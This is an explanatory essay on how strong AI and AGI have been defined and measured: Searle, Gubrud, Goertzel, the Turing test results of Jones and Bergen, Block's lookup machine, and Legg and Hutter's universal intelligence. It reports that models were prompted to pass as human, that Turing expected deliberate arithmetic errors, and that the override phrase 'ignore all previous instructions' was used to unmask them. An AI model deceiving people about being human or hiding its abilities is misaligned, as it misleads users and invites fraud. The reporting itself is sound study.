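# Defining strong AI and artificial general intelligence, and measuring understanding in machines

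## What strong AI and AGI have meant, and what a definition has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad ability at or above roughly the human level. Strong AI is an older, philosophical term for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. Many writers treat the two as synonyms, and both have acquired other meanings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its overview *AGI* that the term is commonly understood to mean a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but that definitions vary between sources. The definition used determines what follows from a claim such as OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that its new model might be AGI or close to it.

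### Strong AI as a thesis about minds

The philosopher John Searle first distinguished weak AI from strong AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). On the weak AI view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. A psychologist can write a theory as a program, run it, and compare the results with what people do. On the strong AI view, the suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" that understands things and has other cognitive states, so its program also explains human cognition.

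Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although this is not in the story. Schank's program could do the same because its designers had given it a representation of what people know about restaurants. Searle accepted all of this, but denied that the machine literally understood the story or that its program explained how people understand stories. He argued this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for handling symbols he cannot read.

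The thesis concerns only whether running a program could ever be enough for thinking. Searle rejected that idea but accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. The thesis also doesn't set any level of ability. "Strong" describes how much someone is claiming about the computer, and a very limited computer could in principle make the claim true.

Later writers used "strong AI" to mean a kind of machine rather than a claim about machines. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for something close to what people now call AGI, and contrasted it with "narrow AI" where Searle had used "weak AI". Current usage can be very loose. Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* uses strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as names for one thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant domain. Searle's sense is older and more exact,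 and it leaves "AGI" free for questions about ability.

### AGI as a banner

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and he needed a term for AI that would remove people from military production. He meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly any part of industrial or military operations where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. These systems did not have to resemble a brain or be "conscious", as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

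Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and it spread instead from a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a few years later. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that the working title was "Real AI". He thought it too provocative because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

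Goertzel considered the term "strong AI" but had two objections. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems, since Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a rather strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for Searle's thesis. Goertzel describes that thesis as the view that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one. Searle's own version is slightly different, because it concerns what running a program amounts to, regardless of how the system behaves, so even people who distinguished strong AI from AGI did not always agree on what "strong AI" meant.

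According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, most AI researchers had turned from thinking machines to special-purpose solutions for particular problems during the 1970s and 1980s. The minority who still wanted to build thinking machines added the "G" to "AI" to set themselves apart, with the *g* factor in mind, the statistical common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. They were also concerned about respectability. Goertzel told the journalist George Musser that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in the field, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had so far had no name, and that its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term distinguished it from run-of-the-mill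 AI.

The book defines AGI differently from Gubrud. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers created it. A system that took orders and had no understanding of itself might meet Gubrud's definition but not this one. An inquisitive machine with the abilities of a bright child might meet the book's definition and still be unable to do the industrial or military work that Gubrud had in mind. Burnell and colleagues slightly obscure this difference by leaving the words "industrial or military" out of Gubrud's definition, which makes it read as more general than he made it.

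### Mind, breadth and level

Neither strong AI nor AGI implies the other. If Searle was wrong about Schank's program, and it really did understand its restaurant stories, strong AI would be true even though the program could do nothing else. If Searle was right about programs, one of Gubrud's systems could run the mine and plan the battle without understanding any of that work. A long record of completed tasks therefore does not establish that a machine has a mind, and an argument that programs cannot have minds does not limit the tasks a machine can do.

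Consciousness, meaning having experiences, also needs to be treated separately. Gubrud explicitly set it aside, and most definitions of AGI leave it out. Yet Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who say "AGI" are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Others, he says, mean superintelligence, which is ability far above the human level.

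Level of performance and breadth of ability vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but in Agüera y Arcas's view they were already general. Even so, the boundary between AGI and superintelligence is hard to maintain in practice. Gubrud concluded in 1997 that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine that reasoned as well as a person could also work without tiring, use fast calculation and databases directly, and be copied without first needing a twenty-year education.

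### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

The current debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first adjust these settings to make the network better at predicting the next word in a passage of text. Predicting well takes a command of grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then usually train the network further to answer questions, work through problems and act, for instance by operating a computer. LLMs are one of several routes toward AGI, and Wang objects that media coverage has led many people to think "AGI" and "LLM" mean the same thing.

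A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists mathematics problems, science questions, commonsense puzzles and programming tasks among the popular kinds. Most benchmarks are public, so that anyone can repeat a result. The paper also points out that "superhuman" performance often means a score above average human accuracy on the benchmark's questions, which is a much smaller achievement than the word suggests. It adds that researchers mostly write as if the score were the capability, so a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

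Nobody tests a model on its own, however. Software called a harness passes it the questions and collects the answers, and also determines what the model can see, what it can store between steps, and whether it can search the web or run code. The same model can therefore score differently in a different harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use and because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of how well it remembers them shows only how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues say that people in the comparison group should at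 least get the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

### What people do when they define a term

Some disputes over the meaning of AGI arise because people use definitions for different purposes. In *Definition*, Hitchcock distinguishes reporting, stipulating and advocating. Someone reporting a meaning claims that people use a word in a certain way, and that claim can be false. Someone stipulating a meaning decides what the word will mean in a given context, which may be unhelpful or confusing but is not a mistake about usage. Someone advocating uses a definition to take a side on an issue. Hitchcock's example is the insistence that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman, which can be both a report and advocacy.

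METR's overview reports the common meaning of AGI and, a few paragraphs later, stipulates that for the rest of the document the term will mean AI that takes over the great bulk of non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, including projects that take months. This is a higher bar than "human-level", so a reader who applied METR's discussion of AGI's risks to a machine on a par with the average person would be misreading it.

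The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition that is part report and part stipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes an explication as respecting the central uses of a term and stipulating the rest, as a "good thing to mean" by it for some purpose. Most careful definitions of AGI are explications. A critic can object that one leaves out a central use of the term, but cannot refute it just by showing that people sometimes use the term differently.

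Definitions also differ in form. An operational definition names the procedure or measurement that decides whether a term applies. Under the "coffee test", for example, which people often attribute to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine counts as AGI if it can enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Other definitions work by typical examples. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and play office politics. A list like that conveys the idea quickly but leaves it unclear whether a machine that can do half of those things qualifies. The coffee test avoids this ambiguity, but it gives engineers an incentive to build a robot that can only make coffee.

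### Four demands on a definition

Carnap, writing about probability, wanted an explication to be similar to the existing concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Wang applied these requirements to intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, and Chen (2026) has since used them to judge six definitions of intelligence, including IQ testing and learning efficiency. The requirements can be adapted to AGI: a definition should fit the clear cases, be consistent, allow someone to assess whether a system meets it, and serve a stated purpose.

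A concept with blurred edges can still have clear cases. Searle understood stories well in English, less well in French, worse in German and not at all in Chinese, but he saw no reason in this to think that his adding machine understood a little. Wang holds that a definition of intelligence must include an ordinary person, should exclude a conventional program for sorting a list, and should not rule out non-human intelligence from the start. Definitions of AGI are harder to test because there is no undisputed example to check them against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates definitions with no actual counterexamples from those with no possible ones. With so few actual cases, much of the testing has to use possible ones, so the literature contains many imaginary machines.

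A definition is consistent if it keeps the same meaning throughout and applies the same standard to people and machines. The meaning changes if someone argues from exam results that a system is AGI, then concludes that it has a mind because AGI is "strong AI". Anyone who denies a machine the label because of a failing that many people share should explain why that failing counts only against the machine.

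Many appealing definitions of intelligence are hard to use for assessment. In Wang's view, defining intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" is not wrong, but it doesn't distinguish what is intelligent from what isn't until someone defines those words, which is no easier. Intelligence may well be a matter of degree, in which case the definition should give some guidance on how to determine the degree.

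The standard for judging a definition depends on its purpose. A commission defining a border wants precision and a lexicographer wants accuracy, so it would be odd to judge either by the other's standard. Likewise, an economist forecasting employment, a lawyer drafting a contract and a researcher choosing what to build next may each need a different definition of AGI. The requirements for a good definition can also conflict. Wang grants that a simpler definition may be less fruitful, and that researchers weigh such trade-offs subjectively. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system, and on what makes a definition good, and still disagree on whether to call the system AGI.

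### From the definition to the test

A good definition still needs a test that measures what it describes. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. A thermometer in direct sunlight can give consistent readings, but they are wrong as a measure of air temperature because the sun has heated the instrument. One can check by moving the thermometer into the shade. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things such as personality that nobody can check directly. Intelligence and reasoning can't be checked directly either, so the evidence has to be indirect.

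A teacher can check a history exam for four kinds of validity. The exam has face validity if its questions look like history, and predictive validity if high scorers go on to do well in later history courses. It has convergent validity if its marks agree with those from other history tests, and discriminant validity if they don't simply follow something else, such as how fast the pupils write. Even on an exam that does well on all four, a pupil who saw the questions the night before can answer correctly without knowing history. LLMs raise this problem on a large scale, since their training text may contain the questions and answers of any public benchmark. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions. They also want several formats for each ability, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores. Low marks can mislead too, since a pupil who knows the period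 thoroughly will still fail an exam written in a language she cannot read.

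## Intelligence as behaviour that passes for human

A machine passes the best-known test of machine intelligence if people cannot tell it from a person. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and computing pioneer, proposed the test as the "imitation game", and most people now call it the Turing test. Language models have recently begun to pass it, so it matters what a pass is evidence of.

### Turing's imitation game

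Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but abandoned it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, the question would be settled by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced it with a closely related question that he could state more precisely.

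In the first version of Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. The machine is therefore judged against how often a man passes for a woman, rather than against a fixed percentage. Later in the paper, Turing restated the game with a machine and a man as the two players, which is closer to what researchers run today.

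Typing hides voices and bodies but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not mention the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. So even in the original version, a machine had to hide some of its abilities to do well.

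Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from the criterion for passing.

Whether Turing meant to define intelligence is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block describes the proposal as an especially influential behaviourist definition, one that refers only to behaviour. But Turing raised the objection that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and so fail the game. He called the objection very strong, but replied that "we need not be troubled" by it if some machine does play well. He thus treated passing as enough for thinking, but not as necessary. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that Turing discussed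 the test again in 1951 and 1952. In 1952 he said that his question was not the same as whether machines think, only near enough for present purposes, which is hard to read as a definition.

### Language models in the game

In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported the first clear passes in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a longer version of the experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

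The study had 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had to choose the human after chatting for up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the median conversation had eight messages.

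The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for keywords and answers with stock phrases. A user who types "My father is afraid of everybody" may be asked what else comes to mind when they think of their father. A machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, but this could also happen because the interrogators are inattentive. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA as a control, to check that their interrogators could recognise an easy case.

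Jones and Bergen ran the language models with one of two prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it some background on the game and recent news. In the persona prompt, they also described a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

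| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

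Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. They were not simply guessing, since they identified ELIZA correctly 77% of the time. The figures also show that Turing's 70% would be an undemanding pass mark. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 did significantly worse than chance among the undergraduates, but it still met Turing's forecast because interrogators overall identified it correctly only 64% of the time, and ELIZA missed the forecast by seven percentage points.

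Jones and Bergen think the need for a persona doesn't spoil the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and a model without any would just reveal that it was an AI. However, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

A newer model seems to have managed that part too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish, expecting a less common language to make imitation harder. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, had it write its own prompt, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges asked only about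 five questions on average, even though games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. A small study also makes it easier to pass when passing means that no difference is detected, and this result is statistically compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the time.

Speech is still harder for machines to imitate than text. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) were about 73% accurate at telling humans from machines in spoken dialogues. But Turing deliberately excluded voices from his game, so this result doesn't count against a machine that passes it.

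### Block's lookup machine

All of these experiments depend on the judges, who may be gullible. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argued that even a machine that would reply sensibly to anything anyone could type might still lack intelligence entirely. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block first improved the view he wanted to refute. If intelligence is defined as passing the Turing test, the test can never be wrong, and a machine's intelligence depends on how easily it fools the human judges. So he considered a definition without judges, in which intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input. He wrote "capacity" so that the definition would include people who are paralysed or who choose to play dumb. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that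 someone could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence.

He then described a machine. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The argument then runs as follows:

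1. If the definition is correct, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine is logically possible, because the list of conversations is finite.
3. The machine has this capacity, because the list covers everything an interrogator could type in the time.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

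The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block accepts that other programmed computers could be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it then showed would be its own. He compares the lookup machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own skill at chess.

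The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Behaviour could then remain the criterion. But Block stipulates that every reply is sensible, so the fault would have to lie in some other feature of what the machine types.

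### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block roughly estimates how many hour-long conversations are possible. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at about 10³⁰, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

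A five-minute chat needs a much smaller table. In Jones and Bergen's median conversation of eight messages, the interrogator would write four. Block also describes a smaller version of the machine, which stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the tree branches only with the interrogator's choices. If the interrogator has 10¹⁵ possible messages each time, the tree needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first message, 10³⁰ for the second and 10⁶⁰ for the fourth. The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so even at one atom per reply the table would need as many atoms as a thousand Suns.

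This estimate depends heavily on the length of the messages. If they have ten words instead of 20, the same assumptions leave about 30 million sensible messages per turn and a tree of about 10³⁰ replies. That is far more than all the storage in the world could hold, but it would fit on a planet. Interrogators can also type nonsense. There are about 10⁴²⁹ strings of 300 letters and spaces, so covering everything someone could type in four messages would take roughly 10¹⁷⁰⁰ replies. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did hit keys at random, and they were unusually good at spotting the machine.

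### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block replies that his argument requires only a logically possible machine, because one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right as an argument against a definition, but it has much less force against someone who treats passing as good evidence of intelligence, as Turing does on the more natural reading. The strength of that evidence depends on which machines could actually produce the behaviour. LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 405 billion adjustable settings, far too few to hold even the smaller tree of 10³⁰ replies, so it must be composing replies that nobody stored for it.

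A machine could also cheat with much less than a complete table. Block points out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest tree and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. The personas used in recent tests partly support this worry. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for the Finnish game allowed evasive answers, forgotten details and changes of opinion, any of which can make a failure look like a personality trait. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. ELIZA's score of 23% is some evidence for this, although a better set of tricks would presumably score higher.

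The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a condition on efficiency, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the exponential growth that makes the table so large. Block objects that this concedes his main point, since the condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his lookup machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, human beings might not. Block's other counterexample is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and so types whatever that person would type. He thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent either, but admits he hasn't fully made the case.

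Dennett's concession only slightly weakens the case for the test. Anyone assessing an actual machine can consider its size along with its behaviour. If it replies sensibly in far more conversations than it could store, it must have some more general way of producing replies. Searle's Chinese room argument concerns the separate question of whether that could ever amount to understanding.

Longer tests strengthen this inference, because each additional message from the interrogator multiplies the tree by 10¹⁵. The test only has to be too long for anyone to have prepared all the answers. Block is right that an unlimited test cannot be a requirement for intelligence, since no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. Conversations in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages. Preparing for a conversation of that length would require about 10¹⁶⁵ replies, while the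 observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms. Among online participants, LLaMa scored 56% in these games and 65% in the shorter ones, while ELIZA scored 17% and 27%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still couldn't pick out the language models.

Harder questioning looks more promising. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few used these tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, rewarding accuracy and running tests for hours, any of which could change the result.

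### What the interrogators were judging

Few interrogators tried to test intelligence. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, while they made small talk in 61% and asked about such things as feelings, opinions and humour in half. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. One of their more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Judges in Finland also relied on style, but less successfully. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in two.

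A machine can therefore win by fitting the interrogator's idea of a person better than the actual person does, which is how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Their results show that some language models can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat with a layperson. This matters for fraud and for trust online, but it is weak evidence that AGI exists, because hardly any interrogators checked the breadth of the models' abilities. Failing the test is even less informative, since GPT-4o and ELIZA scored almost the same even though only GPT-4o can write programs and explain chemistry.

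Turing also described a form of questioning that bears more directly on intelligence. It has no human witness, and he compared it to the oral examinations teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine could do well in this examination without seeming human, and pretending to be a shy teenager who uses slang would not help it.

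## Intelligence as success in every computable environment

Turing's oral examination requires a machine to hold a conversation, though not to seem human. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, dropped the conversation requirement too. They wanted one measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chess programs, so they measured only how well a system achieves goals, regardless of how it works. They expressed the measure as an equation, which makes it fairly easy to see what the definition depends on.

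### From ten definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. The definitions all describe an individual dealing with an environment. Success or profit implies a goal, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it can achieve its goals in many different environments.

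Legg and Hutter grouped the ten definitions because they took a similar view, and treated others separately, so the ten are not a random sample. They objected to Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", for example, because it only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. Their own definition is therefore an explication in Carnap's sense, and a psychologist can reasonably complain that it leaves out something central.

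In the formal version, an agent, π, is anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and receives a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Rewards convey the goal without language, as treats do when training a dog.

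The agent's score in an environment, V_μ^π, is its expected total reward over the whole future. Legg and Hutter require this total never to exceed 1, so an agent cannot get an unlimited score just by running longer.

They include every environment that meets this condition and that a computer could simulate, chance events included. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Simpler environments count for more, where simplicity depends on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula for universal intelligence, Υ:

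Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

In words, multiply the agent's score in each environment by that environment's weight, and add up the results.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that prefer the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the connection they make between intelligence and decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The IQ example shows that people value simple explanations, but it doesn't show that success in one environment should count eight times as much as success in another whose description is three bits longer.

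An environment's complexity also doesn't determine its difficulty. An environment could be extremely complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent did, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments, with K equal to 2 and 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 1/4 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, so its universal intelligence is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.228. Agent B scores 0.2 and 1.0, which gives 0.2 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.081. By this measure, A is almost three times as intelligent as B, even though B has the higher unweighted average (0.6 against 0.5).

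Deep Blue resembles agent B because it is superb at chess, which has a fairly small weight, and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a basic learner that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit regularities in so many environments. They don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they concede that some learning algorithms might beat us. The measure therefore doesn't show where "human-level" lies, and it has no pass mark for AGI.

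Legg and Hutter's definition also gives Block's lookup machine full credit for whatever it can do. They "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They can accept that Block's machine is possible without changing their definition, because it measures how well a machine performs and Block was asking whether a machine thinks.

### The choice of reference machine

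The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To calculate K, one first has to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a different machine may need a longer or shorter description of the same environment. Suppose a second reference machine swaps the two lengths in the example:

| Agent | Score in first environment | Score in second environment | Υ when K is 2 and 5 | Υ when K is 5 and 2 |
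|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.256 |

B is now almost five times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much K can vary. Any of these machines can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. This hardly matters for a description of a billion bits. In Υ, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and most of the weight falls on environments with short descriptions. A difference of three bits changes a weight by a factor of eight, which was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A translating program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly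 intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined the worst case using AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by construction it has the highest possible Υ when it and the measure use the same reference machine.

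If AIXI and the intelligence measure use different reference machines, AIXI can score terribly. Suppose an environment gives no reward ever if an agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and full reward if it starts with any other. If the measure's reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, including Deep Blue or an agent that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score very close to the maximum.

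This last result uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. An agent that always follows the rule never learns whether it is in this environment, since its experience would be the same either way. AIXI with this prior will follow the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the rule is to predict a sequence of bits with a method that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing.

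Making the agent explore more can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. This improves the agent, but the measure still needs weights.

Leike and Hutter call their troublesome machines "unnatural", and nobody would choose one by accident, but it is hard to define a natural one. One could require that the machine and some ordinary machine can simulate each other using short translating programs. That would still allow some dogmatic machines. Suppose such a machine is designed so that AIXI breaks the rule only if it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from obeying. Programs for the ordinary machine then need only about ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating the other way requires a program that includes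 a description of the rule, but that description is very short if the rule is "do nothing". The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

Despite these results, some comparisons between agents are not arbitrary. If one agent beats another in almost all simple environments under a range of ordinary programming languages, designing a special machine to reverse the ranking would be perverse. But Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. This is because, wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other. Ranking all agents on a single scale therefore requires deciding which environments matter more.

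### Making the idea usable

Even with a fixed reference machine, no program can compute K for every string. If one could, we could write a search program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is more than a million bits. The search program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that supposedly no program under a million bits can print. The practical obstacle is that some short programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will stop. Finding a program that prints a string shows only that K is no larger than that program's length, since a shorter one may exist.

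Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. They suggested that a test could sample environments and replace K with a computable measure, such as Levin's Kt complexity. Kt adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, so a search can discard any program that runs too long.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in his C-Test, which asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The harder "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d", which continues with d, has a complexity of 14. People's results on the test were intuitively reasonable. Legg and Hutter's main criticism was that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act on anything.

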